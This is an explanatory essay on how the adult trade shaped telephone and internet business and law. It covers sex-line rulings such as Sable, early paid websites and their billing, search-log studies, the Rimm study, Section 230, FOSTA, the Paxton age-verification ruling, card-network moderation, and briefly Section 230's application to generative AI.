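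The New York boom was short. Adult calls on New York Telephone's network fell from over 14 million a month in 1983 to fewer than 5 million in 1986, and from 37.6% to 12.9% of calls to recorded services, according to the Second Circuit's *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). Unlike Minitel's personals, these lines lost callers as well as market share. But the figures exclude other cities and live-conversation lines, which took credit cards, so Americans may not have made fewer sex calls overall.

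Telephone companies could also refuse to carry sexual message services. Mountain Bell ended Carlin's service in Phoenix in 1985 after receiving hostile letters, and a different appeals court upheld its right to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Firm May Bar Sex Messages, U.S. Court Rules*.

The argument that sex lines influenced later voice technology relies on one person's account, that of Tom Evslin, a former AT&T executive who later founded an internet telephone company. In his blog post *Pornography Drives Technology* (2005), Evslin recalls that 900 numbers were the most important source of revenue for AT&T's "intelligent network", and that callers used them mainly for sex talk. He also says that the first circuit boards for internet calls descended from boards used mainly for sex lines. He was well placed to know, but gives no sales figures. Voicemail and information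 lines also needed equipment that could answer calls and play recordings, so the boards might well have existed without sex lines.

### Keeping children off the lines

Anyone with access to a telephone could call a recorded sex line. In 1983 Congress made it a crime to provide obscene or indecent messages commercially to people under 18, and told the FCC to decide what precautions would protect a provider from prosecution.

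In the United States, the First Amendment protects adults' access to indecent material but does not protect obscene material. Material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by the standards of the local community, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Indecent material describes sex in a patently offensive way but may fall short of obscenity.

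It took eight years and several lawsuits to settle the rules.

| Year | Rule | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Recorded messages only from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern Time, or payment by credit card | Rejected in 1984 because it shut out adults by day and let in children at night |
| 1985 | Access code or credit card | Rejected in 1986 because the FCC had not properly considered blocking devices in homes |
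| 1987 | Access code, credit card or scrambled message | Upheld in 1988 |
| 1988 | Total ban on obscene and indecent commercial messages | Ban on indecent messages struck down in 1989 |
| 1989 | Written request to the telephone company if it bills for the sex line, plus a card, code or scrambling | Upheld in 1991 |

To get an access code under the FCC's rules, an adult applied in writing, and the provider mailed the code after taking reasonable steps to check that the applicant was at least 18. The provider had to cancel a code if it learned that a child had used it. Callers could understand a scrambled message only with a descrambler, a device costing about $15 that they held against the earpiece. The FCC asked states to ban sales of descramblers to minors. Credit cards, which customers later used to pay for subscriptions to pornographic websites, suited live lines because an operator could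 take the card number before the conversation began.

Carlin objected that adults would be afraid to give their names, since the government might subpoena the records. The court thought this danger too remote to invalidate the rules, and noted that callers would be giving their names to a business they had chosen to deal with. Opponents of later age-verification laws for websites raised the same objection.

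Codes were also expensive for providers. New York Telephone's older system could not receive a code from the caller, and connecting to a system that did would have cost a provider $36,000 to $73,000, plus $6,000 to $12,000 a month. At Carlin's 1984 rate of two cents a call, a provider would have needed 600,000 calls a month to cover the highest monthly charge.

A device that blocked calls from the home would not have restricted other adults' access, but few parents seemed willing to pay for one. In a survey for the telephone company Ameritech, over 70% of households with children were interested when the question did not mention a price, but only about 3% to 5% said they would definitely buy it at 75 cents a month. The FCC also pointed out that a child could unplug the device.

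### *Sable* and the written request

Congress replaced these precautions with a total ban in April 1988, three months after the court approved them. Sable sued, and the Supreme Court decided *Sable Communications v. FCC* in 1989.

All nine justices agreed that the ban on indecent messages was unconstitutional. The government could protect children, but it had to use the least restrictive means that would work, and a total ban limited adults to conversations fit for children. The FCC relied on an earlier case in which the Court had let it regulate an indecent afternoon radio broadcast. Justice White replied that radio can surprise a listener, whereas a caller has to dial the number. The FCC had already approved cards, codes and scrambling to keep children out. The Court thought that with these in place, only "a few of the most enterprising and disobedient young people" might get through.

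Six justices also upheld the ban on obscene messages. Sable argued that the ban would force a national telephone service to follow the standards of the country's least tolerant town. The majority answered that Sable could pay for a system to identify where its calls came from. Rubens criticizes this part of the decision because a company that could not adapt its messages to each community would in practice face a national standard, even though the Court insisted that none existed.

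Congress responded with a narrower law, the Helms Amendment. It required telephone companies that collected money for sex lines to block those lines, where technically feasible, for every subscriber who had not requested access in writing. New York already offered free blocking, but parents had to ask for it. The sex-line providers argued that blocking on request was less restrictive and protected children well enough.

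The Second Circuit disagreed in *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991). After more than two years, customers had blocked only 4% of the 4.6 million residential lines that could reach New York's adult numbers. Many of the other lines must have belonged to households without children, and some parents may not have been worried, so the low figure alone does not prove that blocking failed. The court had better evidence from a survey, which found that half of New York households did not know about either sex lines or blocking. Parents might also learn of the calls only when the monthly bill arrived.

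Both systems let an adult choose whether a telephone could reach sex lines, but the new law changed the default. Experts told the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) that the ruling could be fatal to a business that relied on impulse calls.

### Calls through Niue and Guyana

Phone sex lines survived partly by moving their numbers abroad. American Heritage reports that local opposition pushed them from local numbers to long-distance and toll-free ones, then to international ones. A caller might dial a number in Niue, a small Pacific island, and pay a high international toll. Niue's telephone company shared the money with the sex business and forwarded the call over a leased line, typically to operators in Toronto.

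The Helms Amendment may have encouraged sex lines to move to international numbers. It required customers to request access in writing when a telephone company collected an identifiable charge for a sex line and passed on some of the money. On an international call, however, the American company billed for what looked like an ordinary toll, and the foreign telephone company paid the sex business.

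By 1996, an estimated 1.5% of all international calls were pornographic, enough for a small country to earn a lot from them. Niue had 10,000 telephone lines, or four for every resident, so most cannot have been for the islanders' own use. American Heritage also says that Guyana got as much as 40% of its GDP from incoming calls. This figure covers all calls, including those from Guyanese living abroad, and the magazine does not say whether it was calculated before or after the foreign businesses took their share.

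The magazine quotes Frederick Lane, a lawyer who wrote a book about the online sex trade, saying that this spending had "a direct impact" on small nations' ability to build the networks they needed to attract other businesses. The extra lines in Niue make it believable that the spending helped build networks, but the magazine doesn't name any other business that those lines attracted.

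## Selling pornography on the early web

Phone-sex companies could charge for calls through callers' existing telephone bills. The internet had no equivalent billing system, so people selling pornography online needed another way to collect payment. Some had begun working on this before the web existed.

Online pornography sellers started on bulletin board systems. A bulletin board was a computer, often in somebody's home, that other people dialled into by modem to exchange messages, games and files. By the late 1980s home computers could display photographs and store them on hard drives, and scanners let operators copy pictures from old magazines. According to the Internet History Podcast, operators soon found that pornographic pictures were their most popular files, and some began to charge for access. Event Horizons, which employed ten people to scan and post photographs, took in more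 than $3.2 million a year by 1993. Exec-PC made $2 million from over 30,000 subscribers, or about $67 each.

Users supplied many of the pictures themselves, because some boards let members download four bytes for every byte they uploaded. Magazines owned many of these pictures, and in 1993 Playboy won $500,000 from Event Horizons for copyright infringement. One of the company's owners recalled that it then took down any picture in which the woman was too gorgeous and the photography too beautiful.

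Most of the 45,000 American bulletin boards were free. The Internet History Podcast puts the revenue of the paid ones at $100 million a year at their height and attributes this to pornography. Event Horizons and Exec-PC account for only about 5% of that. Boards also offered games and software, and the podcast's total does not separate out the customers who came for those.

Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, was free to anyone with internet access. By August 1996, five of its ten most popular groups were sexual. A year earlier, *Time* magazine had reported that 83.5% of the images on Usenet were pornographic, a figure that writers still repeat. The figure came from a study by Martin Rimm, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, which covered only the groups where people posted images. Mike Godwin, a critic of the study, wrote in *HotWired* that Rimm could not have known the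 percentage for Usenet as a whole. Even a correct figure would apply only to images, and Usenet also carried a great deal of text.

### Sexual chat on AOL

America Online (AOL) was a subscription service that gave home users email, news and chat rooms, and later access to the wider internet. In its early years it charged by the hour, so, like the French telephone administration with Minitel, it earned more when people talked for longer.

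AOL members could choose from a list of public chat rooms, some set up by AOL's staff and others by members. The subjects ranged from rock stars to cross-dressing, but the article *Sex in the Digital City* reports that people in almost all of the rooms mainly flirted or talked about sex. Members used invented names and could send each other pictures, as users of bulletin boards had. Rose, in *Keyword*, counted 7,000 rooms a night in the mid-1990s, when a third of internet users got online through AOL. Some members used the rooms to meet in person. Atlanta alone had six rooms for gay men, and Salon's *You've got male* (1999) describes one user who could swap naked photographs and arrange a date within minutes of entering.

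In a review of *aol.com*, Kara Swisher's history of the company, Kirkus Reviews (1998) stated that much of AOL's revenue came from "cybersex and other forms of adult entertainment". Regan, in another review of the book, *A Too Gentle Look at America's Largest Online Service*, wrote that AOL was in its early days "to a large degree built on chat-room sex talk", and complained that Swisher mentioned the point and then dropped it. Neither review gave a figure.

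AOL's co-founder Steve Case says in Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology* that community features, including chat rooms and instant messages, "always accounted for the majority of our use". This is the nearest thing to a measurement of sexual chat on AOL, though Case does not mention sex there, and the majority includes people writing to friends and relatives. Sexual chat was probably one of AOL's largest uses, but its share of the hours or revenue is unknown.

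AOL later replaced its hourly charges with a flat rate of $19.95 a month, and Kirkus Reviews notes that the company took serious losses during the change. The flat rate removed AOL's main financial reason to welcome long sexual conversations. A member who chatted for 40 hours now paid the same as one who chatted for four, but kept a telephone line busy ten times as long. Sexual chat could still help AOL attract and keep subscribers.

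### How a paid website made money

Many of the first pornographic websites belonged to bulletin board operators who had moved their pictures to the web. Other website owners bought pictures. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, libraries of photographs of Czech and Hungarian models were for sale on CD-ROM for a few hundred dollars. Websites charged members $20 to $30 a month or more, according to the Internet History Podcast, so the first month's fees from a dozen members could cover a $300 disc.

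The website then had to find those members. Mainstream websites would not carry advertisements for pornography, so adult sites advertised on one another. Ron Levi, who founded the large adult site Cybererotica, ran a referral programme called FastCash. Other people built small sites that showed free samples and linked to a paid site, which rewarded them for the visitors they sent. Levi's network eventually included tens of thousands of these small sites.

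Advertisers usually paid each time a page displayed their banner, whether or not anyone looked at it. By 1997 Levi had begun to pay only when a visitor clicked, and later only when the visitor bought a membership. If 1,000 people click on a link and five of them join, the paid site owes $100 at either 10 cents a click or $20 per new member. If nobody joins, it still owes $100 at the per-click rate but owes nothing at the per-member rate.

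Taking payment was harder, because few people in the mid-1990s trusted the web with a card number. Some sites took cheques or card details by telephone. At Red Light District, a Dutch site founded in 1994, customers filled in a form on the web, rang an automated line to enter their card number, and received a token that let them in. CyberCash, one of the first internet payment companies, let people pay online but required them to install software first. Pornography is often an impulse purchase, and each extra step gave the customer time to reconsider. Adult sites therefore quickly adopted SSL, an encryption standard from the browser company Netscape that let customers type a card number straight into a web page.

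Adult sites could lose completed payments to chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a charge and the card issuer takes the money back from the seller. The Internet History Podcast reports that some sites lost 10% to 20% of their charges this way, often because a customer denied knowing about a charge after a spouse found the bill. American Express stopped dealing with pornographic sites in the late 1990s, and the other card networks' rules later shaped what such sites could show.

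Most small sites could not get or keep a merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards. Companies such as iBill and CCBill charged customers through their own accounts, kept 12% to 20%, and passed on the rest. Their names gave no hint of sex, which helped if someone else in the household read the card statement. A neutral name could also cause chargebacks, since a customer might not recognise it a month later.

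Billing companies pooled the risk of many sites so that one bad month did not close a site's account. Pooling did not lower the average share of charges lost, so the trade also had to prevent bad charges. It flagged customers who used free email addresses and compared the cardholder's address with the location of the computer.

At typical rates, a site that signed up 1,000 members at $25 each charged $25,000 in the first month. Chargebacks of 15% reduced this to $21,250, and a 15% billing fee on the remainder left about $18,000. If half of the members came through referral links, at $20 per member, the site owed another $10,000 and kept about $8,000 for pictures, computers and staff. In the second month it owed no referral payments for the members who stayed, so much of the profit depended on people who did not cancel.

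### Danni's Hard Drive

One of the best-known paid sites belonged to Danni Ashe, a former stripper and nude model who wrote the site's code herself. Danni's Hard Drive opened in 1995 and soon had a members-only section. Its annual revenue grew from $600,000 to $2.5 million in 1997, according to the Internet History Podcast, and CNN reported revenue of $6.5 million in 2000.

If all of this money had come from memberships at $20 to $30 a month, the site would have had 7,000 to 10,000 members in 1997 and 18,000 to 27,000 at the time of CNN's report. If the site had other income, it would have had fewer members. These would be small circulations for a magazine, but Ashe did not have to pay a printer or newsagents.

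Danni's Hard Drive, a famous site, took between 0.7% and 4% of American online adult revenue in 2000, depending on which of the estimates cited by Bakker and Taalas is used. Many other sellers shared the rest, and no company dominated the trade as Amazon came to dominate bookselling.

Most of the established pornography companies were late to the web. Greg Dumas, a marketing executive at Hustler in the mid-1990s, could not interest the management in the web, which it considered a fad. He left and founded sites that were making more than $21 million a year when he sold them in 1999. John Stagliano, who founded the film studio Evil Angel, did not regard the internet as competition until about 2003, because tapes and DVDs looked so much better. Sex cinemas that owned 35mm projectors had been just as slow to adopt 16mm film. The people who moved first were mostly newcomers with no older business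 to protect, which counts against the idea that pornographers can reliably spot the next medium.

The paid sites later lost customers to free ones. From 2006, sites modelled on YouTube let users upload pornographic videos, including many copied from members-only pages. Paid sites had used free previews to advertise subscriptions, but many viewers now found a few free minutes enough.

### Which methods began in the adult trade

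The adult trade often gets credit for inventing much of online commerce. The evidence supports early use better than it supports invention.

| Method | Role of adult sites | Mainstream counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for referrals | Early and very large user; invention claimed for Levi | SportSource, a ski and sports shop, probably had the first network in 1994 |
| Card payment on the web | Early user | CyberCash and Netscape developed the tools |
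| Shared billing accounts | Early model, developed for adult sites | PayPal and Stripe came later and did not descend directly from it |
| Email confirmation of new accounts | Invention claimed by Levi | No earlier rival named |
| Video on web pages | Early user; some sites built their own systems from 1994 | RealNetworks and Microsoft supplied widely used software |

Referral payments show how these claims go wrong. The Internet History Podcast names SportSource as the probable originator of the modern system, though it says many in the adult trade credit Levi and believe Amazon copied him. The episode gives no starting date for FastCash and no evidence that anybody at Amazon had studied it. Levi may well have been among the first to pay only for results, which the episode says mainstream advertisers did not widely do until the early 2000s. But someone at Google or Amazon could have reached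 the same idea after seeing banner advertisements disappoint in the same way.

The evidence on video is also mixed. Red Light District had a simple system for compressed video in 1994, and Danni's Hard Drive developed its own, called DanniVision. By about 2000, tens of thousands of full-length adult films were available on the web, while Hollywood was only starting to try online sales. Adult companies therefore sold video early, but their lead over Hollywood doesn't show that they invented the technology, because film studios were unlikely to have invented it anyway. The adult trade also played an early part in live webcam shows.

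Claims about equipment are weaker still. The podcast's presenter thinks that Cisco, Sun and Oracle would have sold less hardware and software without pornography, but offers no sales figures. A better-documented example comes from March 2001, after the boom, when many internet companies had failed. Danny Lewin of Akamai, which delivers web pages and video for other companies, met 15 representatives of the adult industry and told them their industry was a market "we can't afford to ignore". Akamai was looking for customers to replace those it had lost, so the meeting is evidence that pornography helped an internet company through a slump, but it is little evidence of how the web began.

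### Spam, traps and disputed charges

Email cost almost nothing to send, and adult sites sent so much of it that internet providers had begun to block some senders by the mid-1990s. Levi's confirmation message, a response to this blocking, asked new subscribers to click on a link before they received anything else. It let Cybererotica prove to providers such as AOL that people had asked for its mail, and it stopped pranksters from signing up their friends. The practice now protects people from unwanted email and, at least in Levi's account, began with Cybererotica.

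Paying sites for each click they referred encouraged deception, because they earned money even when they sent visitors to pages the visitors had not chosen. Some pages of free thumbnails led to other pages of thumbnails instead of the pictures they promised, and some opened new windows when a visitor tried to leave. Paying only for new members reduced the reward for these tricks, because annoyed visitors seldom joined.

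People who were not looking for pornography also encountered it. Bakker and Taalas cite a survey published in 2003 in which a quarter of American adolescents had come across unwanted sexual material in the previous six months. This happened most often while they were searching or browsing, and next most often when they opened an email or chat message.

Billing abuse is harder to measure. The usual explanation for chargebacks, that embarrassed husbands disputed charges they had made, comes from the businesses that had to refund the money. Some disputed charges were made by thieves using stolen card numbers, which is why sites checked customers' locations. Others may have come from sites that charged people without their agreement. Visitors who gave a card number only to prove their age also gave the site the means to bill them. Some age-checking services openly charged more than $10 a month,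 far above the cost of any check, and shared the proceeds with the sites that sent them customers.

### Sex as a share of web searches

Search engines' logs of what people typed give the best measure of how the web's uses changed. Amanda Spink, Bernard Jansen and others obtained logs from several companies and sorted samples of the queries by subject. *Sexual Information Seeking on Web Search Engines* (Spink, Koricich et al., 2004) summarises the results for Excite, a large American search engine. Sexual queries made up 16.8% of the total in 1997, 7.5% in 1999 and 8.5% in 2001. Each sample contained about 2,500 queries, so the small rise after 1999 may be due to chance, but the earlier fall is too large to be explained that way.

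The University of Pittsburgh's *Percentage of Sex-Related Web Searches Is Down by About Half Since 1997*, a press release for a 2004 book by Spink and Jansen, reports the same halving and an 86% rise in business searches. A steeper fall, from about 20% to 5% between 1997 and 2002, is also attributed to Spink and Jansen, but the Excite samples do not show it.

The number of sexual queries could grow while their share fell, as with adult video rentals. If a search engine handled 10 million queries a day in 1997 and 50 million in 2001, sexual queries at Excite's percentages would have grown from 1.68 million to 4.25 million a day. At those percentages, their number rises whenever total queries more than double, and the web's audience grew by much more than that in these years. The Excite logs can't be used to measure the growth because the researchers took about a million queries each time.

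The reported share of sexual queries depends nearly as much on how researchers define them as on the year. One study of 2001 queries to AlltheWeb, a search engine used mostly in Germany and Norway, classified 10.8% as sexual. Spink and colleagues found 4.5% in a sample from February of that year, counting only queries with explicitly sexual words and excluding medical ones. *Sexual and pornographic Web searching* (Spink, Partridge and Jansen, 2006) put the share at less than 4% by the middle of the decade. Stricter counting could explain part of the apparent fall from Excite's 16.8%.

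These figures are still far below the ones the industry quoted. In November 2000 the search engine AltaVista sold sponsorship of its pornographic searches to Private Media Group, whose chief executive claimed that half of all AltaVista's search terms were pornographic. Three months later, Spink and colleagues found that 178 of 5,000 sampled AltaVista queries, or less than 4%, were sexual. In 2003 an industry group that promoted filtering software claimed that a quarter of all searches were pornographic.

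Lists of popular search words may have encouraged such estimates. People looking for pornography type the same few words, such as "sex" and "nude", while the words in other searches vary widely. In one Excite study, about a quarter of the 63 most common words were sexual, although sexual queries were a small part of the total. But people searching for sex tended to look through more pages of results, so they used more of a search engine's capacity than their share of queries suggests.

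The Excite series starts in 1997, three years after Netscape's browser brought the web to a wide public. The share of searches that were sexual may have been higher among the very first users, or it may have been lower because many of them were at universities and could get free pictures from Usenet.

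## How law and payment rules on pornography shaped platform moderation

Exaggerated figures for online pornography reached both newspapers and Congress. Martin Rimm's 1995 study, the source of the claim that 83.5% of Usenet images were pornographic, appeared while lawmakers were deciding whether to restrict sexual material on computer networks. The law they passed in 1996 still shapes content moderation, meaning the rules, people and software a service uses to decide what users may post, see or generate.

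### What Rimm counted

Most of Rimm's data came from adult bulletin boards, which were not part of the internet. Rimm gathered descriptions of 917,410 files and focused on 450,620 of them, from 68 commercial boards. To qualify, a board generally needed at least four telephone lines and 1,000 adult images. After Rimm dropped text files, animations and unclear entries, 292,114 image descriptions remained. A computer program sorted these by the words they contained. The team looked at only about 10,000 actual pictures, to check that the descriptions were accurate.

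The 83.5% figure covers only image posts in 32 of the thousands of groups on Usenet. *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*, by two Vanderbilt University professors, Hoffman and Novak (1995), criticized the study soon after it appeared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, lists their objections in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*. Rimm had labelled 17 of the 32 groups pornographic. Those 17 held 4,206 image posts, or 83.5% of the total, which implies a total of about 5,000.

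*Time* magazine's cover story mentioned the 917,410 files in one sentence and the 83.5% figure in the next, and many readers took them for a single finding. One of those readers, Republican Senator Grassley of Iowa, told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet" (Grassley, 1995, *Cyberporn*). His speech also placed the article in the Congressional Record.

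The same article contained much lower figures. Pornographic image files made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3%. But pictures take up more space than text, and Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, accepts Rimm's argument that the correct share of traffic was 2.5%. *Time* left out Rimm's survey of the web, which found R- or X-rated images on nine of 11,576 sites.

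Hoffman and Novak concluded that Rimm's findings applied only to selected American adult boards. In *JournoPorn*, Godwin (1995), the EFF's lawyer, compared Rimm's generalization to judging all print by the adult bookshops of Times Square. He also pointed out that students edited the law journal that published the study, and that *Time*'s exclusive deal stopped outside experts from reading it first. *Time*'s writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, said in the Associated Press's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) that he had cut a sentence distinguishing the boards from the internet for lack of space. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called the story by far the worst of his career.

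The study also had less effect on the law than Elmer-DeWitt later suggested. In his 1995 article, he reported that Senator James Exon of Nebraska had introduced the Communications Decency Act months before the study came out, and that a friend had downloaded the pictures Exon showed his colleagues. The Senate had also approved the bill, by 84 votes to 16, before the study appeared. In Elmer-DeWitt's later account, senators looked through a folder of Rimm's findings and then sponsored the bill. Rimm's numbers did give its supporters something to quote as the debate moved to the House.

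### The Decency Act and the Prodigy ruling

Exon's proposal extended the rules for telephone sex lines to computer networks. The final version, the Communications Decency Act of 1996, made it a crime to knowingly send an indecent message to someone under 18, or to display patently offensive sexual material where a minor could see it. A website could defend itself by showing that it had asked for a credit card or an adult identification number, much as the sex lines had.

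Meanwhile, a New York court had made it risky for online services to remove such material voluntarily. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont had sued Prodigy, a subscription service like AOL, over an anonymous message-board post that accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and had volunteers enforce its guidelines. In 1995 the judge decided that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for what its users wrote. A federal court had ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, which had not reviewed the material at issue, was more like a bookshop than a newspaper and was not liable for a libel it didn't know about. A service that deleted some pornography could therefore become liable for every libel it missed, and was safer deleting nothing.

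Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an alternative to Exon's bill that would remove this penalty and leave more of the filtering to parents and companies. Congress put both measures into the same law. The Cox-Wyden measure became Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, and it has two main protections.

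Under the first, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user falsely calls a broker a fraud, the broker can sue the user but generally not the website. The second protects a service that restricts in good faith material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A website can delete every nude photograph, or only some, without becoming liable for the posts it leaves up.

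Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, including the laws on obscenity and child sexual exploitation, or intellectual property law. It also does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information at issue. It gives users few rights against a service, and it does not require a website to explain a removal or hear an appeal.

### *Reno v. ACLU*

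The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups challenged the indecency rules and won at the Supreme Court in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Justice Stevens wrote for seven justices that the rules suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Congress had not defined "indecent", had not let parents decide what their children could see, and had applied the rules to individuals and charities as well as businesses. Some commercial pornography sites already checked ages, but most non-commercial speakers could not afford to.

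The government argued that the law was narrow because it applied only to people who knew they were reaching a minor. This limit gave speakers little protection on an open forum. If one of 100 people in a chat room announced that he was 17, a message that was lawful for the other 99 could become a crime. The Court said this would let any opponent of indecent speech silence it.

The government also claimed that pornography was driving people away from the internet, the reverse of the popular claim that it attracts them to new media. The justices found the government's argument "singularly unpersuasive" because the number of users was growing so fast. The trial court had estimated that there were 40 million users in 1996 and expected 200 million by 1999.

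The Court removed the words "or indecent" from one provision, leaving its ban on obscene messages in place, and blocked the other. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so it survived. Companies remained free to remove sexual material but no longer faced a federal duty to keep indecent material from minors.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and material "harmful to minors". It set a penalty of up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, and again let sites accept a credit card as proof of age. Courts blocked the law before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept it blocked, mainly because filtering software on a family's computer might protect children while burdening adults less.

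### FOSTA

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, the first law to narrow Section 230, to hold websites accountable for sex trafficking. Three women had sued Backpage, a classified-advertising site, saying that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2016 because other people had written the advertisements. FOSTA lets trafficking victims bring certain civil claims despite Section 230 and allows some state prosecutions. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, which covers consensual sex work as well as trafficking.

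Websites reacted to FOSTA before anyone had tested it in court. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. Tumblr banned most adult images later that year, although Apple had already removed the Tumblr app from its store over child abuse material. The FBI was able to seize Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA because Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions.

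The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime only once and that sex advertising had moved to websites abroad, making it harder for the police to gather evidence. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers for *Erased* (2020), a report by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling. Of the 98 who worked online, nearly three-quarters said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small, the group opposed the law, and respondents could not easily separate FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure. But losing a place to advertise and screen clients would plausibly cause both harms.

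Brookings' *How sex drives innovation and digital regulation* treats FOSTA as an early sign of stricter technology law generally, and notes that ratings for sexual films later spread to video games and music. The prediction has not held up well for Section 230 itself. By early 2024 Congress had amended the section only twice, in 1998 and 2018, both times through laws about sex.

### Age verification after *Paxton*

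State legislatures revived the approach that had failed in 1997 and 2004. In 2023, Texas passed a law requiring age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check a government identity document or transaction records, such as those from a mortgage or a job. A site that knowingly breaks the law can owe $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result.

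A federal judge blocked the Texas age-check law because he thought the state had "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court allowed the age checks but rejected a requirement that sites display health warnings. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld the age checks.

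The result depended on how strictly the Court reviewed the law. Under strict scrutiny, the test the trial judge had used, a state must choose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling goal. Justice Thomas instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important goal without burdening speech substantially more than necessary. Under that test, Texas did not have to show that filtering software would work less well.

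Thomas reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary part of that power. In 1968 the Court had upheld a ban on selling a "girlie" magazine to a 16-year-old, a case Groskaufmanis describes in *What Films We May Watch*. A shop can ask a young customer for identification, and Thomas saw the Texas law as the online equivalent. He distinguished *Reno* and the *Sable* case on telephone sex lines as rulings about outright bans that also shut out adults.

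According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kagan argued for the three dissenters that the law burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its content, which ordinarily calls for strict scrutiny. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* accuses the majority of motivated reasoning. The shop comparison is imperfect because a cashier who glances at a driving licence usually keeps no record, while a website or its contractor could. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Constitutional Law Leading Case* agrees that the Court departed from precedent but expects a limited effect, since no other kind of speech is protected for adults and unprotected for minors.

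Under the one-third rule, a general social network can carry more pornography than a small adult site and still need no age checks, because most of its posts are about other things. The Court accepted this gap because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to deal with every source of a problem.

At least 21 other states had similar laws when the Court ruled, and Ohio and Missouri added rules later in 2025. *Paxton* makes such laws difficult to challenge on free-speech grounds. Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, has blocked visitors from most of these states. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues found that Google searches for Pornhub fell by about half after the state laws took effect, while searches for a large rival that did not check ages rose by nearly half. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a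 user's location, rose by about a quarter. Much of the demand evidently moved elsewhere, though search data can't show how many of these people were minors.

Britain's rules have no one-third threshold, so they also cover social networks. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required any service that allows pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as a face scan, an identity document or a credit card. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Pornhub complied at first, but its owner closed the site to new British users in February 2026, arguing that the law was sending people to sites that ignored it.

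### Card networks as moderators

A website that follows the law can still lose the ability to accept card payments. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks that serve merchants, and they can fine a bank whose customer breaks those rules. The banks and payment processors pass the rules on to websites, and may drop a site to avoid the risk. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it gives a website no claim against a private company that refuses its business.

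In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that Pornhub carried videos of rapes and of children, and that some reappeared after victims had them taken down. At the time, anyone could upload a video without proving their identity. Within a week the site had restricted uploads to verified users, and Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing its payments. Pornhub then removed all videos from unverified accounts, about 10 million of its more than 13 million. Nobody knows how many of these showed abuse, but they included videos that consenting adults had posted lawfully.

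This is the best evidence for payment controls. Victims had complained for years, and the card networks helped bring about in days a change that the courts had not. In 2021 Mastercard turned the response into general rules. Banks must now ensure that adult sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in material, review the material before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. People who appear in a video can appeal to have it removed, but Mastercard announced no matching appeal for uploaders whose lawful videos a site takes down.

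Pornhub could survive on advertising, but OnlyFans, where fans pay performers by subscription, depended on card companies and banks. In August 2021 OnlyFans announced a ban on sexually explicit videos and pictures, and its chief executive blamed banks that had refused to handle its money. Performers protested, since they stood to lose their main source of income because of decisions by companies with which they had no contract. OnlyFans dropped the plan within a week, saying it had obtained assurances from its banks.

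Payment companies also have legal reasons to be cautious. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a woman to pursue a claim that Visa had knowingly helped Pornhub's owner make money from a sexual video of her as a child. Visa then suspended payments for advertising on the owner's sites.

The July 2025 dispute over video games involved fictional characters. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which owns the game store Steam, removed many such games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, without warning their creators. Civitai, a site for AI image models, had lost its card processor two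 months earlier.

Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both statements could be true, because a card network can write a vague rule that a processor interprets cautiously, leading the store to remove a game. The main objection to this kind of control is that it leaves the developer with no clear decision to appeal.

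### Section 230 and AI-generated output

Section 230 was written for services that carry other people's words and pictures, but a generative model produces new ones. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Cox, who helped write the law, believes it does not protect a chatbot's output. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, though neither opinion binds a court.

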